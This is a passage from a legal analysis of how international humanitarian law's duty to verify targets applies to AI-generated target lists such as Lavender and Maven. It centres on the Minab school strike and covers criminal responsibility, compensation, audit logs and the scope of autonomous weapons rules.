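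The American military long rejected the presumption of civilian status. In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in 2015, it denied that customary law contained such a presumption and argued that one might demand more certainty than war allows. In July 2023 the manual was revised to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives", a change that Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) describes as a reversal. The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify a target, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

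Officers can set aside the American presumption on the basis of whatever information is available, if they assess it in good faith. That information may be an old database entry. The presumption would therefore not protect a school that a database lists as a barracks, unless the duty to verify also requires someone to look for newer information.

### Four parts of verification

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, decides whether the law allows an attack on the target, and confirms that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information describes. Sari calls the last part individuation. In Wolf's example of how it can fail, officers carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, then order pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell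 it from similar civilian factories.

Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but he derives the four parts of the duty from the treaty's wording and history. The same duty binds an officer who works from a list of candidate targets.

| Part of verification | What a candidate list does to it | What the approving officer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The software has chosen which data to search, and may show only what supports the entry | Ask for a recent image, a map search or another source |
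| Assessing reliability | One score can hide old records and weak sources | Check dates and sources, but not work out the software's error rate |
| Characterising the target in law | A label such as "militant" already contains a view of who may be attacked | Apply the law, if the entry shows what the person did or how the building is used |
| Individuation | The entry is a name, a phone or a set of coordinates | Very little, because someone must do this just before the strike |

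The officer who approves a target is poorly placed to assess how reliable the software is. A single entry on the target list doesn't show, for example, that the supplier might have tested the software in a desert when the army is using it in a town. Only the people who test the software can supply that information, and the officer's approval is weaker without it.

Characterising a target is a legal judgement that an officer can make only from facts. Under the American manual, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attacking someone. The 20-second check that the Israeli officer B. described supplied hardly any facts, so the legal judgement depended almost entirely on Lavender's label.

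The duty to verify a target continues after the target has been approved. Sari reports that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals say explicitly that putting someone or something on an approved target list is not enough, and that the attacker must keep reassessing the entry against current intelligence until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. Danish forces are also expected to identify targets using several types of information, preferably independent ones. A map symbol and an intelligence report that both come from the same detector would not meet that standard.

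States once disagreed about who owes this duty. Switzerland and Austria argued during the negotiations that only senior commanders could realistically carry it out. The British manual now applies it to anyone with some discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. An officer who sets the threshold for a candidate list seems to fit this description. It is less clear whether an engineer who left a default setting in place years earlier does, because the engineer was not planning any particular attack.

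### Precautions before the officer sees the list

Most writing about verification and AI concerns how much time the human operator has and how much he or she trusts the machine. Wolf looks for precautions that militaries can take in other parts of the process. He uses the press reports about Lavender as an illustration without vouching for them.

Wolf would start by measuring how often the software is wrong and how many of its mistakes the reviewers catch. A commander needs those figures to judge what any other precaution would achieve and to compare methods. If analysts make fewer mistakes without the software, returning to that slower method is a possible precaution. Wolf does not assume that they do, and he sees no inherent reason why software must be less accurate.

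The next choice is which features the software looks for. Some features are the legal reason for the attack, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others are proxies that tend to accompany a legal reason. A uniform is a proxy, since soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, but in many wars it is so reliable that the difference hardly matters. Where fighters wear no uniform, software can combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten of a set of features has a 90% probability of being a fighter. The probability is 75% or 80% for nine features and 70% for eight.

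A military then has to decide how closely a person must match the profile to be listed. Wolf imagines software that is right 99% of the time about people who match its profile fully, but only half of the real targets do. Suppose there are 1,000 fighters. The strict setting lists 500 of them and about five civilians. If a looser setting found 800 fighters and 90% of its entries were correct, it would also list about 89 civilians. Loosening the setting would therefore add 300 fighters and 84 civilians, so only 78% of the added names would be correct. A commander deciding whether to loosen it needs that 78% figure, which can't be seen from the 90% average for the whole list.

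Wolf also recommends giving reviewers a feature the software has not used. Otherwise they can only judge whether the result seems right from some of the same data, and he doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time operations allow. If the fighters in the training data mostly belonged to one ethnic group and the civilians to another, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and it will then make more mistakes in a town where the civilians belong to the first group. To reduce such bias, militaries can choose different features or methods. Finding the listed person is a separate task with its own errors, so software that matches faces or follows phones needs its own threshold and test.

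The law requires these measures only where they are feasible, which for Wolf means that their humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage. A software change might halve the number of wrong entries but delay the list by a day. If 200 of 1,000 entries are wrong, the change keeps 100 civilians or civilian objects off the list, compared with five if only ten entries are wrong. The delay is much easier to justify in the first case.

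This helps commanders reason about precautions, but the comparison has no common unit, and the commander who bears the military disadvantage also decides how much weight to give it. The comparison also requires an error rate, which has to be measured on people or buildings whose true status is known. When the NSA searched for couriers in Pakistan, it had seven phones known to belong to couriers.

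### Can an officer verify a target by trusting the list?

Lawyers who emphasise reasonableness ask whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information available at the time, that the target was lawful. Britain recorded a similar understanding when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, and an international appeals chamber applied such a test in 2019 in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader. On this reading, a reliable list can help an attacker meet the duty. Commanders have always approved strikes based on information from analysts they have not met and informants whose names they do not know. If tests show that software is right more often than those people, relying on it seems no less reasonable.

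Sari goes further and finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification to human beings. He thinks a machine could in some circumstances perform all four parts, if it does so reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But where people can feasibly check a target with more confidence than the machine, he adds, the attacker must let them do so, other things being equal. This condition matters for candidate lists because an officer already approves each entry, so a better check would mainly take more time.

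In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele argues for a stricter reading, under which commanders must assess the software as well as the target. She writes that having a person make the decision is not enough if opaque or poorly tested software produced or filtered the information behind it. The ICRC's insistence on human legal judgement supports this reading. An officer who sees only a name and a score, and approves, has repeated the software's conclusion. The officer cannot question a bare score the way a commander can question an analyst, by asking how he knows something and what would change his mind.

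Both readings rule out relying on a list that nobody has properly tested. They differ on whether a list can be relied on if it does well in tests but includes no reasons for its entries.

To verify a target, the officer needs evidence about that particular target that does not come from the list, more than an explanation of why the software listed it. Suppose software lists a vehicle for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and the officer obtains a new photograph that shows a tank with enemy markings. The officer has verified the target without understanding the software. An explanation such as "changed phones three times" does little to verify a target.

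Both readings require the attacker to get such evidence when feasible. The disagreement matters most when the attacker cannot feasibly get it, as with a rocket launcher that will drive away in two minutes. A commander could then rely on a detector that has proved accurate in similar conditions under the reasonableness reading, but the target would remain unverified under the stricter one.

Lavender's targets seldom required a decision within two minutes. A man at home usually stays there longer than that, and the officers described people whom analysts could have examined for longer. One officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. As a claim about feasibility, this is only partly convincing. Analysts' hours are scarce, but if a target matters little, postponing the attack on him sacrifices little military advantage.

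### Why there is no legal error rate

States have not even agreed how sure an attacker must be about a single target. Sari collects the different standards.

| Source | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
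| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Only Norway's standard converts easily into a number, a probability above 50%. The hypothetical list of 585 entries used earlier would fail it at 15% precision, and would still fail at 45%, its precision after reviewers had removed 80% of the wrong entries. At 77% the list would pass on average, but the standard applies to each target, and some entries can be probably wrong while others are almost certainly right.

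International judges have also insisted on looking at individual targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals chamber refused to infer from the character of an area that attacks on it were lawful. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian before attacking him for taking part in hostilities. By that standard, a sample showing that a list is 90% correct is weak support for attacking any individual on it.

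Sari thinks it is wrong to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. A commander might reasonably fire on a probable missile launcher aimed at a city, yet need far more certainty before bombing a suspected clerk's family home. A single permitted error rate would therefore be wrong for at least one of these strikes.

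Such a rate would also fail to measure effort, which is what Article 57 requires. Two armies could each have lists that are 10% wrong. If one has done everything it can and the other could have halved its mistakes with an afternoon's work, only the first has complied. A legal limit of 10% would give the second army no reason to do that work.

The drawback of having no required number is that each military decides for itself how accurate is good enough, as Israeli officers say theirs did when it accepted a 90% result for Lavender. Wolf thinks that an extremely high error rate, if reviewers do not correct it, could make the attacks indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, however much effort the military made to verify targets, but he does not say how high the rate would have to be. States might find it easier to agree on a duty to measure the error rate than on a maximum rate. That duty would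 include measuring again whenever someone changes the threshold or moves the software to a new place.

### What was feasible at Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab, which a military database still listed as part of a naval base, is an unusually clear test of the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Sari lists danger to the attacker's own troops and competing demands for reconnaissance among the military considerations that can excuse a less thorough check, but a satellite photograph of Minab posed no danger to American troops. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* notes that the weapon was a guided missile, which meant that someone had selected the target in advance.

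Just Security considers it difficult to reconcile the use of years-old data with the duty to verify a target when the site was fixed, American forces could observe it, and unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use. Rona adds that a visual inspection might even have shown children with backpacks. Kumar (2026), of Human Rights Watch, argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that any reasonable commander would require regularly updated satellite imagery. Kumar also notes that the attack took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran.

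The planners' best defence is that they are being judged in hindsight. Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who points out that journalists identified the school from open sources. But the journalists were examining one building that they already knew to be important, while the planners had more than 1,000 targets. It may not be feasible to check that many targets at once in the same way.

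That defence is weaker because the attackers set the pace themselves. The need for surprise may have justified acting quickly against missile launchers, which would scatter once the war began, but commanders could have struck those first and rechecked the buildings before attacking them.

Sari's four parts help to locate the failure. Staff did not gather a recent picture or find the note an analyst made in 2019, and they gave too little weight to the age of the record. The legal characterisation followed from those mistakes, since a building that belonged to a naval base would have been a lawful target. Individuation succeeded only in the narrow sense that the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen. NATO's doctrine calls for more at that stage: reasonable certainty just before the attack that the target is a military objective.

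Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit, because the duty to take care continues during an attack. If the missiles were in flight together, there may have been no chance to reassess it.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses the attacker

Lawyers disagree about whether the strike broke the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians and civilian objects. Rona doubts that it did if the officers honestly believed the building was part of the base. Just Security treats the rule as objective, so that an attack on a school violates it on its face, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Under the US standard, a sincere but negligent belief would not make the strike lawful.

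Commentators disagree much less about the duty to verify. Rona writes that the strike "almost certainly" breached it, and Just Security calls the failure to obtain current intelligence a separate violation. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* finds that the preliminary investigation points to serious violations of the rules on precautions. On 2 April, more than 100 US-based international law experts stated that the strike probably violated the law of war. They included Michael Schmitt, who had defended the careful use of tools like Lavender.

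The American manual, as quoted by Kumar, says that "mere poor military judgment", including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. Officers could therefore argue that they trusted the Defense Intelligence Agency's label in good faith. But the first feasible precaution the manual lists is a review of how accurate and reliable the information about a target is, and good faith does not explain why nobody checked how old the label was.

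The defence is even weaker if, as CNN's sources say, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. The presumption of civilian status applies only when there is doubt, and officers who trusted the label may have had none. But an alert that a record is years out of date is a reason to doubt it, and someone who overrides the alert can no longer say that nothing suggested a problem.

The people who planned and decided on the attack had a legal duty to verify the target, whether a person or a program passed on the wrong label. That duty included any part of the verification they had left to software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have made an existing failure worse even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

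These analyses rely on press reports and leaks. The military's findings were still unpublished in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and in September Erfan still described the review as unreleased. The full report could change the legal assessment. A breach would be harder to establish if the report showed that an analyst had studied a recent picture of the building and misread it, because the law requires attackers to make every feasible effort, not to be right.

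## Who answers for a wrong entry on the list

A state that fails to take feasible steps to verify a target breaks the law of war, but that breach does not by itself make anyone a criminal. Criminal courts judge individuals and usually ask what each one knew or intended. Candidate lists make knowledge or intent hard to establish, because many people contribute to an entry and few of them see what the others have done.

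### The people behind an entry

| Who | What they could have known about an error | Which law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the data | When someone last checked the record | Mostly workplace or military discipline, unless they help plan the attack |
| Developer of the software | How often it was wrong in tests, and in what conditions | Mostly the contract with the military |
| Whoever sets the threshold | How many more wrong entries a lower threshold lets in, if anyone has measured it | The duty to verify, if they set it for a planned attack |
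| Analyst | What the sources behind the entry show, and what is missing | Military discipline, and the duty to verify if they have a say in the attack |
| Lawyer | Whether the facts in the file would justify an attack | Professional and military discipline |
| Approving commander | How old the evidence is and which warnings are unresolved | The duty to verify, criminal law, and responsibility for crimes by subordinates |
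| State | All of this, once it collects the information | State responsibility, including a duty to make reparation |

Criminal law can in principle apply to anyone in the table who knowingly helps to commit a war crime, but this is very hard to prove for the people at the top of the table.

At Minab, the analyst who noticed the changes to the building in 2019 probably knew more about the entry than anyone who later approved it. But the analyst had no power over the attack, and the commanders who did never saw the analyst's note.

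Developers face little legal risk. Crootof points out that American military contractors have an indemnity against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Contractors have a reason to build dependable products because they want to win the next contract, but that incentive applies only to defects that the military discovers and attributes to the software.

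### When a mistake becomes a crime

Kumar explains that failing to take feasible precautions is not automatically a war crime. A court would also have to find criminal intent, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough. In 2003, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The US military generally requires that those responsible acted knowingly and intentionally. An officer who sincerely took the Minab school for part of a naval base did not commit a war crime on the American view, however poor the checks were. On the tribunal's view, whether it was a war crime depends on whether the officer knew there was a serious risk of being wrong.

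American prosecutors have a further difficulty because their military code does not list specific war crimes. They would charge a soldier who killed a prisoner with murder, just as they would one who killed a spouse. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, says applying such offences to targeting decisions is like forcing "a square peg through a round hole".

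A long list also makes recklessness harder to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander overrides warnings about old data on 300 targets, and that one such entry in 100 is really a civilian building. Each entry is 99% likely to be correct, but if the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 is wrong. The commander can be almost certain of ordering an attack on a civilian building without knowing which target it is.

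A court that looked at each of the 300 targets separately would find a small risk each time. The jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Kumar quotes, gave the example of someone who shells a town and takes "a high and unjustifiable risk" of killing civilians. Overriding hundreds of warnings in bulk is closer to that than to an honest mistake about one building. Whether the risk was unjustifiable would depend on how long the checks would have taken and the consequences of that delay.

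The UN fact-finding mission classed the suspected war crime at Minab as an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the finding rests on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have argued it more convincingly. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical, although its author has no doubt that both sides committed war crimes during the conflict. One difficulty is that indiscriminate attacks are usually not properly directed at a specific military objective, whereas the missiles at Minab hit the building that planners had chosen. The mission noted that the United States had not replied to its requests for information.

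### Treating software as a subordinate

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that there is an "accountability chasm". In their hypothetical case, software identifies a building as a weapons store from its size, heat and activity, and missiles destroy it within minutes. The building was actually a shelter for displaced families. They ask which of the programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders is criminally responsible, and propose that courts adapt two existing doctrines to decide.

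Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty if he knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy would treat software as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it, so developers, procurement officers and operators could count as its commanders, along with military commanders. They would also apply accessory liability, which covers people who help someone else commit a crime. The software would be a "digital co-perpetrator", and anyone who knowingly relied on it in a way that made unlawful outcomes more likely could be liable. They prefer this approach to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and think it needs no new treaty.

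Comparing software to a subordinate works well when the software's error rate is known. A commander who learned that one in ten of the people his soldiers identified as fighters were not fighters would have to act. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, their superiors had similar information about the software. They could have raised the threshold for listing someone, demanded a proper check of each name or stopped using the lists.

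Comparing the program to a commander's subordinate is less helpful when nobody knows about the error. Command responsibility also normally requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a program cannot intend anything, so courts would have to drop that requirement or find a guilty person elsewhere. An engineer who wrote a ranking formula years earlier has nothing like a commander's control over troops. At Minab, Maven seems to have started from a label in the military's own records, so even a court that accepted a program as a subordinate would soon ask about the people who kept those records.

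Accessory liability raises a different problem, because software can lower the error rate while increasing the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose analysts approve 100 targets a day without software, five of them wrong, and 400 a day with it, 16 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the number of mistaken attacks more than triples. Courts would have to decide which of these matters when judging an officer who chose the software.

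A court would also need jurisdiction to apply a new doctrine. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a new doctrine at that court would probably do little for the families in Minab. The court does claim jurisdiction in Gaza, so the doctrine has a better chance of mattering there.

### Errors that belong to a whole system

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons. Heller argues that if a machine attacks the wrong target and nobody is guilty, this is no different from a soldier's accident. He thinks an accountability gap matters only if machines make it larger than it already is.

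Bo accepts that a gap in accountability already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors, because people and software increasingly produce errors together. Programmers set the basic parameters, workers label the training data, and the software influences what the user chooses. Bo would therefore hold the whole system of people and machines to account for its errors. She applies this to decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons, since both can propose targets by matching sensor data to a stored profile.

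The strike at Minab is best described as a failure of the whole process. An outdated record, a note in a separate tool, an expected warning that never came and a civilian-harm team cut to one person all contributed, and none of them alone explains the strike. The danger is that each person involved can blame the others. Criminal courts cannot convict a process, and saying only that the process failed could excuse everyone in it.

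Bo avoids this in her own analysis of the strike, which the Asser Institute published in March, by looking for the points where someone had a choice. Planners can select the data that a platform uses and turn on functions that flag old information. She argues that setting these up badly already breaches the duty to take precautions. Someone who never opened the entry for the school could therefore be responsible for the conditions that allowed the school to pass as a target.

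She also argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the planners would find it difficult to deny having at least accepted the risk. That went too far on the facts known in March, because an officer who trusts a wrong label may not realise there is a risk. CNN's later reports that commanders bypassed warnings considerably strengthen her argument.

### Compensation for accidents

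Crootof thinks the debate about whether AI caused the Minab strike misses the point, because the Pentagon was using a deeply flawed process to select targets. She cites research covering more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. After 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but it eliminated the positions under Hegseth, which Crootof describes as stopping work on a problem the military had already identified.

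She accepts that nobody should be convicted if nobody acted wilfully, and that a state is not responsible if it has done nothing internationally wrongful. Together, these standards leave what she calls a legal loophole for accidents. She proposes a mechanism to compensate civilians and formally recognise the harm, which would also give militaries a reason to make fewer mistakes.

As the law is written, the loophole is smaller than this suggests. Kumar notes that a government that violates the law of war owes full reparation, and that it can violate the duty to take feasible precautions without intending to harm civilians. If the United States breached that duty at Minab, it owes reparation even if every officer acted in good faith. The loophole covers only attacks in which the military took every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong target.

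In practice it is much wider, because victims have almost nowhere to bring a claim. Crootof points out that even when a court finds a state responsible, individual victims may receive nothing. The United States sometimes makes ex gratia payments without admitting wrongdoing, but Kumar writes that these are not meant to meet international standards of compensation. The military rejected a claim from Barakat, who lost an arm at Barisha, so he did not receive even an ex gratia payment.

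A scheme that paid whenever a strike killed civilians by mistake would spare families having to prove who made the mistake. A family in Minab would not need to know what Maven recommended or who overrode a warning. For the same reason, the government could pay without finding out what went wrong, and the next outdated record would stay in the database. How much the payments encouraged care would also depend on who funded them. If a central fund paid, neither the agency that kept the record nor the company that built the software would have much reason to change.

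### What the approving commander could have found

Militaries' simpler answer is that the commander who approves the strike is responsible. They rarely present this as a legal theory, but it follows from Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions and from the Israeli military's account of its approval process. If a responsible person approved every attack, there is no gap in responsibility.

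Holding the commander responsible has clear advantages. The commander can cancel a strike, delay it or demand more evidence, and cannot escape responsibility by calling the software complicated. Every officer also knows in advance who will answer for the decision.

A commander can only correct an error that he has a way to find. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or a week without sleep, so no commander could have personally checked the first day's list for Iran. The commander who approved the Minab strike had to rely on staff, and the file apparently did not contain the 2019 note. But commanders could have known that much of the intelligence was old, that the system had raised warnings and that hardly anyone was left to check for civilian harm. It is fairer to hold them responsible for approving the list under those conditions than for failing to recognise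 a playground.

The person who approves the attack often did not create those conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, for example, had not written the broad criteria that produced the symbol on their screen. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend up the chain of command to the highest levels, because a senior commander can order measures that a junior one cannot. At Minab, those with this duty would include whoever decided how many targets to strike on the first day.

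At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics also doubted whether people could authenticate targets fast enough. Scharf and Bazzy warn that insisting on human oversight where it does not work can divert attention from technical safeguards or bans. The experiments in which people deferred to a robot's random answers support the witnesses' concern, although the participants had far less time and information than a commander usually has.

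Responsibility also means little without consequences. After American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing at least 42 people, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that these violations were not war crimes because the attack was unintentional, and imposed what Kumar calls minimal disciplinary measures. She writes that American inquiries into incidents from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 did not investigate them as possible war crimes.

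### What happened to the Minab investigation

The Pentagon announced an administrative investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. Such an investigation establishes facts and recommends further action. An official told NPR that it would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened".

The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April, and they stayed there. In May, Cooper, the head of the command, promised to make them public once the work was finished. According to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), he told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. If he said this, he was still placing the school inside the base, although satellite images showed that a barrier had separated the two for about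 ten years. In late June, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The next day, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) said the public was "no closer to getting answers" about why the strike had happened or who was responsible.

In July Cohen reported that the military had also not ordered a standard intelligence review, the last of three phases in which American forces assess the damage from a strike. The first two phases cover basic questions, such as whether the missiles hit the intended target. They were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called it unprecedented to skip this phase after such a prominent strike.

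A US official told CNN that the general's investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The military wanted a body with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. This is reasonable, because the DIA kept the record with the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own work. The official attributed the delay after April to failures that went back years and needed more examination.

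But the general then delivered the findings to Central Command, whose officers had prepared the coordinates and approved the attack. An independent investigator had written the report, but the command under investigation controlled who could read it. According to Cohen's sources, it let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. The sources suspected "damage control". A year earlier, a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

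Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir changed the software after the strike, so the secrecy did not prevent all learning. But outsiders cannot tell whether those changes address the causes the general found.

On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators gave the Pentagon a week to disclose the investigation's findings. They asked for an unclassified version, a briefing for Congress and a plan of specific corrective actions. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

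On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg story by Crust News, a small and openly hostile outlet, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also describes the plan.

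In early December, after the elections, there is still no sign of the report. Two weeks after the vote, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still judging the legality of the strike from "the available evidence". A second part, Just Security's *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), followed a day later.

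Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. He is right about the first weeks, because the legal questions depend on what the attackers knew. Nine months later, the main obstacle is that the US government has not released its findings. The State Department said it did not consider the UN mission's report credible, but the United States had not given the mission those findings.

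Those findings are needed to apply any of the four positions on responsibility properly to Minab. A prosecutor would need to know who saw the warnings, and someone studying the whole system would need to know where the 2019 note went. Compensation could begin without either answer, but the published accounts of the investigation mention no payments to the families.

### Records that would let an outsider trace an error

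Bo suggests logging decisions so that investigators can reconstruct them. The useful records are fairly ordinary, and past cases show what each could reveal.

| Record | What an investigator could have learned from it |
|---|---|
| The source of each label and the date someone last checked it | How long the Minab school had carried a military label without a proper check |
| The entry's score, the threshold and the software version | How many people in Gaza became targets each time officers lowered the threshold |
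| Warnings, and who overrode them | Who approved the Minab target despite an alert, and how many other targets had the same alert |
| The reviewer's time and reasons | Whether 20 seconds was normal for a name from Lavender or one officer's habit |
| The share of entries that reviewers rejected | Whether they removed anything close to the 10% of names thought to be wrong |
| A link from each strike to the software behind it | Whether computer vision helped to find the parked car beside which al-Rawi died |

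The rejection rate is especially useful because it is simple. If a sample shows that 10% of a list of 1,000 entries is wrong, reviewers should reject about 100. If they reject only ten, they have removed at most about a tenth of the errors. A higher rate doesn't prove that they are doing well, since they may be rejecting correct entries. An investigator would also need to check samples of both the rejected and the approved entries.

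Review times need similar caution. A typical time of 20 seconds is strong evidence that nobody looked closely, but an hour may only mean that an analyst left the file open while doing something else. Written reasons help distinguish careful review from idle time if analysts must name the evidence they used rather than just tick a box.

Bo mentions audit trails based on blockchain, a way of storing records so that later changes leave a trace. This would stop an officer from quietly altering a log after a strike. It would not correct a false entry, so the Minab label could have stayed in such a record for ten years.

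Militaries have good reason to keep some of this secret, because an entry may come from an informant or an intercepted call. An inspector with a security clearance could read the individual entries, while the public received only statistics, such as the age of the latest image for each day's targets, the share of entries rejected and the number of strikes approved with unresolved warnings. An enemy would learn very little from these statistics if the military published them some months later.

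The inspector would need a separate copy of the log, made when the commander approves the target and before anyone knows whether the entry is wrong. If the only copy stays with the command that carried out the strike, that command can withhold it, as Central Command did with the Minab findings after April.

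## Rules for autonomous weapons and whether they cover target lists

Rules on autonomous weapons tend not to cover software that only proposes targets to a person, so they are unlikely to require such logs for it. Governments have discussed these rules for more than a decade, and the most developed texts are a US military directive and a draft that government experts are writing in Geneva. Both texts deal with weapons that attack by themselves.

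### "Select and engage"

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A system must do both to qualify. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, came close to selecting people but could not attack anyone, and Maven's users order the strikes themselves.

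The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests and use data sources that staff can audit. Recognition software built into an armed drone would therefore need testing as part of the weapon. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably does not cover a separate platform such as the Maven Smart System. This is uncertain because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out.

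The directive's strictest requirement, approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, applies to many autonomous weapons but not to semi-autonomous ones. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which American diplomats said in 2016 was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

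A target list could keep a weapon out of the strict category. If an officer approves 300 vehicles in one batch and sends drones to find and destroy them, the vehicles might count as a "specific target group" that an operator selected, even though software chose every one. The Pentagon's own examples are narrower, such as a "particular formation of enemy tanks", and Just Security finds it unclear how tightly bounded a group must be. It gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, leaving them to search for tanks that supposedly belonged to it. An approved list can also be out of date by the time the drones arrive.

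The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

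The word "identify" was one of the most disputed points in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The draft at the time referred only to selecting and engaging. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair later put "identify" back. This doesn't bring in software that only identifies targets for people to attack. The three verbs are joined by "and", so a system must do all three to meet the definition, and adding a verb can only narrow it.

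According to a United Nations transcript, delegates at the experts' session in September 2026 heard that a system stays inside the definition if a person sets only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system decides which objects within that class to identify, select and engage. A state therefore could not avoid the rules by having a person name only the class. An officer who approves individual entries on a candidate list does more than that, and so probably keeps the weapon outside the definition.

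The software that makes target lists contains no weapon and does not engage targets. A clause on automation bias in a Geneva instrument would therefore help people who supervise autonomous weapons, but it would not protect anyone from an officer who defers to a list unless states widened the instrument's scope.

### A directive under revision

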